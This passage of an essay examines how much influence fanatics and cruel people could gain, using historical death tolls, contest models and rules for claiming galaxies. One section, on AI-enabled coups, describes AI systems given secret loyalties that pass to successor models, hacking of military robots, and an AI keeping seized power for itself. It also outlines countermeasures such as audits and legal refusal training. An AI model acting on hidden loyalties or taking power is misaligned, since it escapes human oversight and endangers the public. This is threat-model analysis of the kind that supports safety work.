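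Scholars disagree about ISIS in a similar way. Leverett and Leverett (2017) reject the claim that its rise mainly reflects something wrong with Islam. Kalyvas (2018), in *Jihadi Rebels in Civil War*, compares jihadi groups with the Marxist rebels of the Cold War, because both were revolutionaries fighting civil wars. Walt attributes much of ISIS's success to the American invasion of Iraq, the divisive government that followed and the war in Syria. These conditions explain why ISIS could seize a third of Iraq, but not why it then enslaved Yazidi women.

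### Counting the dead

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* tries to measure how much of the worst violence involved fanatics. Althaus and his co-authors found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst events killed 181 million of these people, or 68%. Althaus and his co-authors consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten. Of the other two, they attribute Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

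They then classified the events that each killed more than 500,000 people, 253 million in total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths, or 69%, and non-fanatical actors for 40 million, or 16%. The remaining 15% fell into neither group. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%.

The 69% figure includes every death in each event classified as fanatical, so it doesn't mean that those people would have lived if nobody had been a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors call fanaticism one of the few most important causes in the eight worst cases, alongside others such as economic collapse and rivalry for power.

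The count of eight depends on how events are grouped. The top ten includes the Second World War as three entries, all fanatical. Merging them would leave six fanatical entries and make room for two more events, so the count could be anything from six to eight. According to the essay, adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the count to seven.

The percentages depend on which famine deaths are counted. Althaus and his co-authors include the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They exclude the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and famines in British India, which killed 25–30 million, because they think nobody intended those deaths. But their totals for the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo include deaths from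 hunger and disease. The table shows how different choices would change the 69%. It assumes 30 million deaths from the Great Leap Forward famine, 30 million from the famines in British India and 20 million from the Taiping Rebellion.

| Choice | Share of deaths from fanatical actors |
|---|---|
| As published | 69% |
| Add Indian famines as non-fanatical | 61% |
| Add both famines, Mao's as fanatical | 65% |
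| Add both famines as non-fanatical | 56% |
| Reclassify the Taiping Rebellion as non-fanatical | 61% |

None of these changes alone brings the share below half, which would require moving about 48 million of the 174 million deaths out of the fanatical group. The most likely source is the Second World War, because someone could blame much of the fighting on ordinary rivalry between states and count only the Holocaust and similar killings as fanatical. The claim that fanatics caused most of the deaths therefore depends largely on how one explains that war.

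One reader suspected circular reasoning, since a dataset limited to intentional killing might inevitably implicate fanatics. Althaus answered that people also kill deliberately for land, profit or power. That is a fair reply, and the Congo is an example of such killing. A bigger limitation is that three or four regimes account for so many of the deaths. If Hitler and Mao had died young, the same method might have given a very different percentage.

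### Are conquerors as dangerous as fanatics?

Starting in 1800 also leaves out the Mongols. Fandom's *List of wars and anthropogenic disasters by death toll*, a wiki, gives 30–70 million deaths for their conquests and 25 million for the Qing conquest of China in the seventeenth century. Medieval death tolls are little better than guesses, but even the low figure would put the Mongols among the worst killers in history, and the world had far fewer people then.

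The critic who cited the Mongols as conquerors without fanaticism thinks the real danger is an imbalance of power. The Mongols had a better way of fighting than their neighbours, as European colonisers later had better weapons, and in his view both would have attacked with or without an ideology. He compares ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without a rider. He would therefore spread power widely rather than try to ensure that powerful people are kind.

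Althaus replied that wars are more likely between equals, because the weaker side in a lopsided contest usually gives in. He pointed to the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no rival and wars between states were rare. But this is only one period, and American dominance did not prevent the Rwandan genocide or the wars in Congo. Moreover, giving in protects people only if the stronger side accepts their surrender.

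The Mongols usually accepted submission. A city that opened its gates had to supply tribute and troops, but most of its people could expect to live, and the Mongols exempted the clergy of several religions from tax. A city that resisted risked a massacre. The Jews of occupied Europe had no such choice, because the Nazis wanted them dead whatever they did. A conqueror who wants only to rule has little reason to keep hurting people who obey him, but a fanatic may only begin the punishment he intends once he has won.

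This supports Althaus's view that fanatics are the greater danger when it comes to surplus resources. A pure conqueror could still do enormous harm through indifference. Leopold wanted rubber and had no doctrine that required Congolese people to suffer, but his men cut off workers' hands as punishment. His rule is one of the ten worst atrocities on Althaus's list.

Pure conquerors may also be rarer than the argument assumes. Güyük was certain of his right to rule, treated refusal as defiance of heaven and accepted almost any means of enforcing his rule. That comes close to the fanatical triad, even though he didn't hate unbelievers. Leopold and Napoleon are clearer examples of pure conquerors.

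A conqueror's heirs inherit his power but may not share his attitudes. The Mongols who ruled Persia tolerated Buddhists, Christians and Jews for decades. In 1295 their new ruler, Ghazan, converted to Islam and ordered his followers to destroy the country's Buddhist temples, churches and synagogues. He soon relented towards the Christians and Jews, but Buddhism in Persia never recovered.

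## Does ruthlessness win a contest for resources?

Leopold's rubber was cheap because he forced people to collect it. A competitor who paid his workers would have had higher costs and might have gone out of business. If ruthless people can usually get what they want more cheaply than others, a few of them could end up with a large share of all resources, even if most powerful people have fairly ordinary personalities.

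### One ruthless contestant against nine

Economists often study contests for resources with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Each contestant spends resources to compete, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total spent. The same mathematics applies if the contestants split the prize in proportion to their spending.

Suppose ten contestants compete for a prize worth 1. Nine of them pay 1 for each unit of effort. The tenth pays half as much, because he is willing to lie, steal and use forced labour. If y is one contestant's effort, c is what he pays per unit, and Y is the total effort of all ten, then:

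expected gain = y/Y − c × y

Extra effort raises his chance of winning at a rate of (Y − y)/Y² per unit. He does best to keep adding effort until that rate has fallen to what a unit costs him:

(Y − y)/Y² = c

Multiplying both sides by Y and rearranging gives y/Y, his chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 − c × Y

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, call this a share function. They show that there is exactly one outcome in which no contestant would gain by changing his effort. To find it, note that the ten chances must add up to 1:

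10 − (9 × 1 + 0.5) × Y = 1, so Y = 9/9.5 ≈ 0.947

The ruthless contestant's chance is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.947, or about 53%. Each of the others has about a 5% chance, compared with 10% if everyone had the same costs.

Halving his costs makes him ten times as likely to win as any one rival, because he also buys more effort. He spends about a quarter of the prize's value, and each rival spends about a twentieth. If all ten had the same fixed budget, his chance of winning would be only 2 in 11, or 18%. Most of his advantage depends on being able to outspend the others.

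The number of rivals matters too:

| Ruthless contestant's cost per unit | Chance against nine rivals | Chance against one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 53% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 80% |

In a contest among ten, a ruthless contestant who needs 10% fewer resources than the others for the same effort nearly doubles its chance of winning. If two contestants need only half as many resources as the others, the other eight do best to give up. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that enough contestants with such an advantage will drive everyone else out.

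Someone who isn't ruthless can get the same advantage by wanting the prize more. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) allows contestants to differ either in ability or in how much they value the prize. A theorem used in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) implies that a contestant who values the prize twice as much as each of his nine rivals also wins about 53% of the time.

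A fanatic who values surplus resources a hundred times as much as each of nine satiable rivals will win them about 99% of the time, even if he never breaks a rule. But if one of the nine is instead an altruist who values the resources as much as the fanatic does, the two will each have a 50% chance and the other eight won't compete. The fanatic's chance of winning depends heavily on how many well-meaning people also have linear preferences.

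Contests can also reward spite. Suppose two people with equal costs compete for a prize worth 1. Each does best to spend 0.25, for an average gain of 0.25. If one spends 0.5 instead, his average gain falls to 0.17, but his rival's falls to 0.08. The extra spending puts him ahead of his rival on average, which helps him if only the richer of the two survives to compete again. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* credits Leininger (2009) with explaining spiteful preferences in a similar way.

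### When the others can respond

The model has no courts, and its contestants meet only once. Suppose instead that a court confiscates the prize from a ruthless winner half the time. Effort is then worth half as much to him, which exactly cancels his lower costs, so he wins 10% of the time and keeps the prize 5% of the time. If the court confiscates it only a quarter of the time, he still wins about 38% of the time and keeps the prize about 28% of the time.

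Moderate enforcement can remove even a large advantage from ruthlessness, as long as the court is stronger than the winner. It won't work if the prize is control of the army, because the winner would then be stronger than the court.

Excluding cheats from later contests is a weak deterrent when honest contestants gain little. After subtracting the value of his effort, the ruthless contestant gains 0.28 of the prize on average. In an honest contest between ten equals, each gains only 0.01, because their effort uses up nearly all they can expect to win. If he values present and future prizes equally, he would have to miss 27 honest contests before he regretted cheating once. If the ten instead shared each prize equally without fighting, each would get 0.1, and he would regret cheating after missing two. A bad reputation therefore deters cheating most where honest people have something valuable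 to offer one another.

Ruthless methods can also destroy some of the contested resources. But the ruthless contestant would still do better by fighting than by accepting a tenth of the resources peacefully, unless he destroyed about 64% of them. Damage that ruins everyone else might therefore not deter him.

Trust matters more over long periods. If a trusting society grows by 3% a year and a fearful one by 2%, the trusting one will be only 5% richer after five years but twice as rich after 70. If both spend the same fraction of their income, being twice as rich is enough to match a fearful society that gets twice as much effort for each dollar. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people in offices lost about as much power through meanness as they gained through intimidation.

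### What ruthlessness has gained

Fanatics and malevolent people can use tactics that others refuse to consider. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Iran's use of child soldiers in human wave attacks and the Soviet Union's vast biological weapons programme. Neither example shows a large benefit. Iran's war with Iraq ended in 1988 with the border roughly where it had been, and the Soviet Union collapsed without having gained much from the programme. The essay also concludes that lethal experiments on prisoners, such as those of Japan's Unit 731, gave no regime a large advantage. It warns that this could change if a regime could profit from exploiting digital minds.

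Threats have worked better. North Korea's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but other countries leave its government in power partly because they believe it might do terrible damage if attacked.

Fanatical movements also have followers who will die for them, and a malevolent leader can use their devotion without sharing their beliefs. From October 1944, Japanese kamikaze pilots sank dozens of Allied ships by crashing into them. The attacks increased American losses but did not stop the American advance, and Japan lost pilots and aircraft it could not replace.

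Some fanatics are very patient. Mao's army lost most of its soldiers on the Long March of 1934–35, but he persisted and took power 14 years later. A dictator can also impose decades of hardship for a distant goal, while an elected leader must face voters every few years. But the essay concedes that Mao and Hitler were often impatient. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao tried to transform China's economy within a few years, with disastrous results.

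Finally, ruthless governments tend to spend more on their armed forces. Full democracies spend about 40% less than authoritarian states, on average, and North Korea may spend a quarter of its income on its military. However, South Korea has about twice as many people and is more than 20 times richer per person, so it could match the North's spending with less than 1% of its income.

### What it has cost

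Dogmatic people make mistakes that their rivals can exploit. Some Nazis dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which was one reason Germany failed to build an atomic bomb. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united a reluctant American public against Japan. But the German V-2 rocket and the Soviet atomic bomb show that fanatics can be practical when power is at stake.

Fanatics also have trouble keeping allies, since communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists usually regard one another as enemies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, which then did most of the fighting that destroyed his army. This handicap is smaller when others need a fanatic's help. Despite Stalin's record, Britain and the United States supported him against Hitler.

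Talented people leave if they can. The Hungarian-born physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller all left Germany around the time the Nazis came to power, and later worked on the American atomic bomb. A regime can prevent such losses by closing its borders, as North Korea does, but it can't make the people it keeps think freely.

The handicaps of ruthlessness seem to have outweighed its advantages over the past century. Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost their wars, the Soviet Union collapsed, and liberal democracies now produce about 75% of the world's economic output. But these are only a few cases, and Stalin, one of the most ruthless rulers in history, was among the winners of the Second World War. The record would also look very different if Hitler had been slightly more cautious.

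### What a decent rival can copy

The essay refers readers to *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He examines the idea that people with good aims can copy any successful strategy and differ from their rivals only in how they use the resources they gain. For example, a charity can invest as shrewdly as a miser. If good people could always copy their rivals in this way, being good would not put them at a disadvantage.

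Carlsmith thinks the assumption that decent people can copy ruthless people's strategies may fail in important ways. A decent person can't copy a strategy that consists of lying, or one that causes the suffering she wants to prevent. She may also lose if she stops to reflect and her rival doesn't.

Carlsmith's most worrying example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for something pointless, would burn less of it. Ordinary rivals could agree not to race, but a locust would have no reason to join them because it wants to race. Preventing locusts might require strict control over who may expand, which Carlsmith also finds frightening.

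He does not think sadists are necessarily good competitors. A sadist who would do anything to win has the advantages of ruthlessness, but cruelty pursued for its own sake uses up resources, as Germany's deportation trains did in 1944. A cruel person therefore has a reason to behave sensibly until he has won, which would make him harder to recognise.

### When the ruthless do best

A short contest favors ruthless actors, because they benefit from a lie or a surprise attack immediately, while their mistakes and the loss of allies and scientists weaken them gradually. They might win a contest for the surplus that ended within a few years, before this damage mattered, but one that lasted for centuries would give more open societies time to overtake them.

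How the contest divides the prize also matters. If contestants share it in proportion to their effort, the nine scrupulous people in the first example get about 5% each, which is more than enough for anyone whose wants can be fully met. If the winner takes everything, there is a 53% chance that a ruthless person owns it all and the scrupulous people get nothing.

The rules also affect how hard people try. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds that stronger players try harder than weaker ones when only the winner gets a prize, but less hard when everyone except the loser gets one. Guaranteeing most contestants a prize could therefore reduce the benefit of being strong, whatever the source of that strength.

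Small fanatical groups may do better in indecisive struggles. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough. So a winner-takes-all fight helps a ruthless contestant who is already strong, but it could eliminate a weak one.

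Weak enforcement favours the ruthless, as the court example illustrates. Enforcement among distant stars would also depend on who had the legal right to claim what.

### Seizing power with few helpers

A coup is the extreme case of a fast, winner-takes-all contest in which the winner also controls the courts. Lenin, Mao and the rulers of revolutionary Iran all came to power by force. Hitler took office legally, but only after a failed coup in 1923. Fanatics may be more willing than others to attempt a violent takeover and better at it, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests they might be only somewhat more likely to try. The essay puts more weight on what they would do after winning.

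Plotters have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If each person in a plot has an independent 95% chance of going along with it, a plot that needs ten people has a 60% chance of keeping them all, and one that needs a hundred has a 0.6% chance.

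Real soldiers don't decide independently, because most want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when plotters could keep other troops from intervening, and that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

The report warns that AI systems better than the best human experts could remove the need for human helpers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make his systems loyal to himself and have them pass that loyalty on to their successors, including any the army later bought. A small group that kept the best systems for itself could use them to hack military robots, or to design and build a private army before anyone noticed.

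*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, will spread to other developers, so that fewer people would be needed to cause serious political disruption at a critical moment. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, which would still require people or machines to run the country.

If AI replaced people, fanatics' devoted followers would no longer give them an advantage, because anyone could have equally obedient machines. But fanatics would also suffer less from having few allies and driving away talented people. Their poor grasp of facts might still hurt them if they insisted on AI systems that conformed to their dogma.

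Relying on machines is also dangerous for the plotter. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, with few people left to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a fanatic who is certain of success may ignore the risk.

A successful coup could be very hard to undo. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A ruler who didn't need workers or soldiers would have little to fear from strikes or mutinies.

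### Making a coup harder

Forethought recommends that AI developers train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that independent auditors check the models, training data and code for such loyalties, and that security rules apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, it says, so that no small group has sole access to them.

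Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and divide control of it, so that nobody could command enough machines to stage a coup alone. They would also avoid merging all advanced AI development into a single project unless reducing other risks required it.

These rules would be hardest to apply when they mattered most. In a constitutional crisis, two officials may both claim to be acting legally, and an AI trained to obey the law would have to decide between them. Strict rules could also make AI less useful, which would give leaders an excuse to remove the rules.

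Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that some, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This second point is less reassuring about fanatics than about ordinary ambitious politicians, because fanatics would probably keep looking for a way to seize power.

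## Which rules for claiming resources would give a cruel minority a large share?

Nobody owns the stars yet, so how much a cruel person could get depends partly on the rules for claiming them. To compare the rules, imagine a civilization of 100 people with equal wealth on Earth. One has a linear wish for cruelty. Ten have other linear wishes, such as happy lives, shrines or copies of themselves. The other 89 are satiable and would be content with a small amount of resources close to home. The surplus is every galaxy a probe can reach, and nobody may take a galaxy from its owner by force.

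| Rule | Cruel person's share | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no resale | 1% | Just over 50% if he first makes 99 copies of himself |
| Equal shares, free resale | 9% | 46% if he is ten times as rich as each rival |
| Auction | 9% | 50% if he is ten times as rich as each rival |
| First possession | 9% if all 11 start together | Over half with a short lead, nothing if the majority goes first |
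| Majority vote | 0% if the majority bans cruelty | More if the majority wants some people to suffer |
| Unanimous bargaining | 9% early, 1% late | 36% if he could claim 30% without a deal |

### Equal shares

If everyone gets an equal share and can't sell it, the cruel person's share stays at 1%. The satiable people have 89% and leave most of it unused.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues for banning the sale of claims to galaxies. It responds to a scenario in which people can sell these claims and a few end up with most of them. The ban would also cover loans secured on the claims and thousand-year leases, since a long enough lease is effectively a sale.

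Copying is harder to deal with. If the cruel person made 99 copies of himself before the division, he and his copies would be 100 of 199 people, with just over half of the galaxies and a majority in any vote. The essay suggests counting copies as one person. He could still raise a great many children to share his aims, although the essay notes that forcing those aims on them could violate their rights.

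If people can sell their shares, the satiable sell to the 11 who always want more. With equal buying power, the cruel person ends up with:

1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9.1%

The number of satiable people does not appear in this formula, because whatever they own goes to the others. His share depends only on how many other people have linear wishes and how much they can pay. If he had twice as much to spend as each of the ten, he would get a sixth of the 89% for sale and keep his original 1%, about 16% in total. With ten times as much, he would get about 46%.

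Satiable people's reasons for selling are less obvious. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that they would rather have safe resources near Earth than distant ones that aliens might already occupy. Suppose a buyer offers one nearby galaxy for ten distant ones, each with a 50% chance of being taken. The satiable owner is then certain to get everything he wants, and the buyer gives up one galaxy for an expected five. But an owner who already has all he wants gains almost nothing from a sale, so even a mild dislike of cruelty might lead him to refuse a cruel buyer, who would then need someone else to buy for him. If half of the satiable people's claims were never for sale, the cruel buyer's share would be about 5%.

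The essay on permanent inequality cites Russia in the 1990s as a precedent. The government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies, most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. Those Russians sold because they were poor, whereas the satiable people in the example sell because they have enough. The precedent shows how quickly an equal division can become unequal, but not that people who have enough would sell.

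### Auctions and early deals

In an auction, nobody starts with a share, so the number of galaxies each person gets depends on how much they can spend. With equal wealth, the cruel person again gets a little over 9%. If he is ten times as rich as each rival, he has half of the money and buys half of the galaxies. Selling all the galaxies as a single lot would be much riskier, because the richest bidder would get everything.

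People might also trade away their claims before the surplus exists. Forethought writer finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, explains that someone who doesn't mind risk can insure someone who does, in return for more resources on average. A person with limited wants who fears hardship might promise away his galaxies in a rich future in exchange for help in a poor one. Someone who values each extra galaxy as much as the last would gladly accept, since nearly everything he wants lies in the rich future. He would then have a right to most of the galaxies before they became available.

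finm thinks early deals could benefit everyone who makes them, but would limit how much of their future resources people can stake. With a limit of one half, the cruel person's share in the example would be no more than about 5%, if everyone had equal buying power.

### First possession

Under first possession, a galaxy belongs to whoever reaches it first. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how fast one civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach.

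In their plan, robots mine Mercury and turn it into mirrors around the Sun, which supply power for more mining. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, the robots would take the planet apart in about 31 years. The mirrors would then power launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build more probes to settle the rest of the galaxy.

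Probes that used antimatter to slow down could travel at 99% of the speed of light and reach about 4.1 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 to each galaxy, because collisions with dust would destroy most of them. The mirrors would launch them all in a little over two hours. Their slowest design, which uses nuclear fusion, would take six hours.

In the example, even if the cruel person controlled only a hundredth of this power, he could launch antimatter probes at every reachable galaxy in about ten days. The ten-day figure depends on the machines being tiny. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-ton machine based on a 1980 design. Launching those would take about 4,400 years with all the mirrors and about 440,000 years with his share.

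A head start matters most inside the solar system, because the power that mirrors collect can be used to build more mirrors. To grow from one square kilometre to a complete shell around the Sun in 31 years, their area must double about every seven months on average. At that rate, someone who began two years before ten equal rivals would have about 11 times as much mirror area as each of them, and would end up with more than half of the Sun's power.

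Over longer distances, speed matters more than an early start. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would take 3.1 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at 99% could leave half a million years later and still arrive first. Slow probes can also reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones out of range. At half the speed of light, a probe could reach only about 116 million galaxies.

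A first-possession rule, which gives resources to whoever claims them first, rewards people who will spend almost anything on speed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a race to claim resources could waste much of what is at stake and favour Carlsmith's "locusts". The paper proposes attaching conditions to every launch instead.

The majority could also use first possession to shut the cruel person out. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group with no use for the universe might still send probes everywhere, to stop others from settling it. But the group would have to act before he did, because a fugitive who left fast enough, in a direction nobody noticed, might be impossible to catch.

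Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. By their formula, getting one probe to the farthest galaxies takes about 31 launches, but it would take more than 700 trillion with ten times as much dust. The race might then be confined to the Milky Way and its neighbours, which would still leave hundreds of billions of stars to claim.

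### Votes

The 89 satiable people could outvote everyone else and ban cruelty everywhere. They would give up very little, since they don't need the surplus. But if they didn't care what happened far away, they might vote for a plan that gave them everything near Earth and let the other 11 divide the rest.

A vote works less well against a weak cruel wish that many people share. In a thought experiment from the Forethought article on moral public goods, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values copies of himself a thousand times as much as some good that everyone cares about. Acting alone, each would spend everything on copies. But if all agreed to fund the shared good, each would get a million times as much of something he values a thousandth as much, so he would be a thousand times better off. Voters could fund the shared good this way through a tax.

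The article mainly discusses good causes, but it notes that sadism could also be a shared goal. The same tax could pay for punishing people whom most voters hate. Under free resale, hardly any voters who want this only weakly would pay for it themselves.

The survey on eternal punishment is a reason to take this seriously, although only a minority in each country met all the researchers' criteria for counting as wanting a system that inflicts such punishment.

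### Bargaining in which everyone has a veto

A unanimity rule gives the cruel person a veto over any plan that leaves him out. Economists often predict the result of such bargaining with a formula by John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. If two people both want as much as possible of ten galaxies, the formula gives them five each, because 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4 or the product of any other split.

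If nobody gets anything without a deal, the 89 reach their maximum gain with a tiny amount. The product is largest when the other 11 split the rest equally, so the cruel person again gets 9%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in the Forethought essay that the timing of the bargain matters. If people bargain now, those who mainly want comfort may settle for it. Once they are already very rich, they may have only a weak preference left, one that is linear in resources, and offering them more comfort won't persuade them to accept a smaller share. Nash's formula doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so they would then get as much of the surplus as anyone else, and the cruel person would get 1%.

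What he could get without a deal matters even more. Suppose he could claim 30% of the galaxies by launching early, and the others would get nothing. The formula would give him that 30% plus an equal share of the remaining 70%:

30 + 70/11 ≈ 36%

These figures are based on the assumption that the galaxies are ordinary property and that nobody minds what he does with them. People who did mind would be worse off with each galaxy he gained, so they would bargain over both the size of his share and how he used it.

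### Are cruel people more likely to want more?

The 9% figure depends on an assumption that favours the cruel person, which is that every cruel person in the example has a linear wish, compared with about a tenth of everyone else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly guess that if altruists are 1 in N of all people when the bargaining takes place, they may be about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences. The guess can't hold if more than one person in ten is an altruist, because altruists would then make up more than 100% of that group.

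The reason for the guess is that few people today have cosmic-scale wishes, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain why the altruists' advantage may shrink. Long reflection with the help of advanced AI might lead many other people to adopt linear views, and great wealth might leave selfish people with only the wishes that can never be fully satisfied.

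For cruel people, the equivalent of the factor of ten is:

share of cruel people whose cruel wish is linear / share of all people with any linear wish

In the example this is 100% / 11%, or about 9. But suppose a population of 1,000 includes ten cruel people, only one of whom has a linear wish for cruelty, and 100 people with other linear wishes. After free resale, that one cruel person would own 1/101 of the surplus, or about 1%, which is no more than the share of cruel people in the population. The other nine cruel people could still do great harm with the few resources they wanted.

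A high factor is more plausible for fanatics than for sadists, whose pleasure in cruelty may reach a limit. There is no direct evidence for either number in the formula.

The cruel person's share also falls as more people find harmless uses for galaxies. If half of the satiable people in the original example came to want galaxies for art or exploration, and valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, free resale would leave the cruel person with about 1.8%.

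### What the law settles

The main treaty on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means (text published by UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs), so a government can't legally annex a planet by getting there first.

Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty's ban on "national" appropriation covers private claims. Some say "national" refers only to governments, so individuals may claim what they like. Others answer that a property title means little unless a government upholds it, and that upholding it would itself amount to national appropriation. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their citizens do in space, which favours the stricter reading.

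For materials, a 2015 American law is close to first possession. As New Space Economy describes it, American citizens may own, use and sell any minerals they collect in space. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. The comparison fails if someone can take everything, because anyone who dismantled Mercury could own every piece of it without ever having claimed the planet.

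In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier compares two other models for governing resources near Earth. One follows the rules for deep-sea mining, and the other gives mining rights to states, much as the International Telecommunication Union coordinates their use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ternier tends to favour the deep-sea model.

Nobody wrote these rules with galaxies in mind, and any state can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. *On owning galaxies* argues that people who expect today's property rights to extend to galaxies lack imagination. *How to make the future better* proposes restrictions that would take effect later, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. Countries might accept such limits more easily while they still had little to lose.

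### Shutting out good minorities

Suppose one of the ten people with other linear wishes is an altruist who wants to create as many happy lives as possible. She and the cruel person each own 1% of the galaxies without resale, and 9% each with free resale and equal buying power. Neither rule depends on what people do with their property, so a change that shrinks the cruel person's share shrinks hers equally.

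Voters could treat the two differently, but if they were uneasy about digital minds, they could also ban all of them, which would stop her as well as him. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that majorities may forbid things that they don't especially value but a minority values highly. Majorities have silenced good causes before. In 1836 the US House of Representatives voted to set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them, and kept some form of that rule until 1844.

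If someone could enforce it, a ban on causing severe suffering would leave the altruist free to act. A ban on transferring galaxies would be simpler to write, but it would also stop the 89 satiable people from giving her the galaxies they didn't want.

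## Could a small cruel share outweigh a benign majority's share?

In the examples of different claiming rules, a cruel person often ended up with between 1% and 9% of the galaxies, and other people owned nearly all the rest. Whether the future was good on balance would depend on how much good the others did per galaxy and how much harm he did per galaxy.

### The break-even share

Let s be the cruel share. Suppose each unit of resources in benign hands produces g units of value, and each unit in cruel hands produces b units of disvalue. Then:

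total = (1 − s) × g − s × b

The total is negative once s is larger than:

g / (g + b)

| Harm per unit divided by good per unit (b/g) | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

If a cruel person controlled one galaxy in 11, or about 9% of them, and did ten times as much harm per galaxy as everyone else did good, his harm would cancel out their good.

Both g and b are averages, and idle or worthless galaxies bring g down. In the earlier example with equal shares and no resale, 89 of the 100 people leave theirs almost unused. Suppose nine others build shrines that are of no value to anyone else, and one altruist fills hers with happy lives. Because g is averaged over 99 people's galaxies, it is only 1/99 of the good she achieves per galaxy. If the cruel person does as much harm per galaxy as she does good, his 1% is enough to cancel hers. Similarly, b is smaller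 if he spends only part of his share on cruelty.

The formula also applies to probabilities, if one judges a gamble by its average result. Althaus and Baumann worry about a malevolent dictator who gains permanent control of the observable universe, with nobody left to restrain his sadism. A 1% chance of that, with a benign future otherwise, has the same average value as a future in which cruel people are certain to own 1% of the universe.

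### Is pain cheaper to produce than pleasure?

Carl Shulman named the two extreme uses of resources in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). "Hedonium" is computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" produces as much pain as possible. His default guess is that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain.

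In animals, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's explanation is that an animal loses all its future offspring to a deadly injury but gains a few at most from mating once, so evolution would favor injury hurting more than sex pleases. He sees no reason for the same imbalance in hedonium and dolorium, which don't have to keep an animal alive and breeding.

Someone who cares only about total pleasure minus total pain could then estimate the value of a future as:

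H × energy spent on hedonium − D × energy spent on dolorium

Everything except hedonium and dolorium would be too small to affect the total much, including ordinary human lives on any number of planets. Shulman finds this encouraging, because the total is positive as long as there is moderately more hedonium than dolorium. He thinks even quite weak benevolence could achieve this, or some people might turn themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment.

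But it also means that most of a benign majority might have little effect on the future's overall value. If 98% of resources went to pleasant, ordinary civilizations, 1% to hedonium and 1% to dolorium, the hedonium and dolorium would roughly cancel out, and a slightly larger share of dolorium could make the future bad overall. The number of sadists would then matter less than whether they outnumbered the people who wanted hedonium.

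The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain may be easier to produce than pleasure. Poking a nerve causes agony, while scientists find it hard to induce strong pleasure. Shulman replied that this reflects how evolution wired animals, and that artificial minds would not need the same wiring. Damage to an animal happens in one place and is easy to detect, so a direct connection from nerves to pain is useful, but what is good for the animal is harder to identify.

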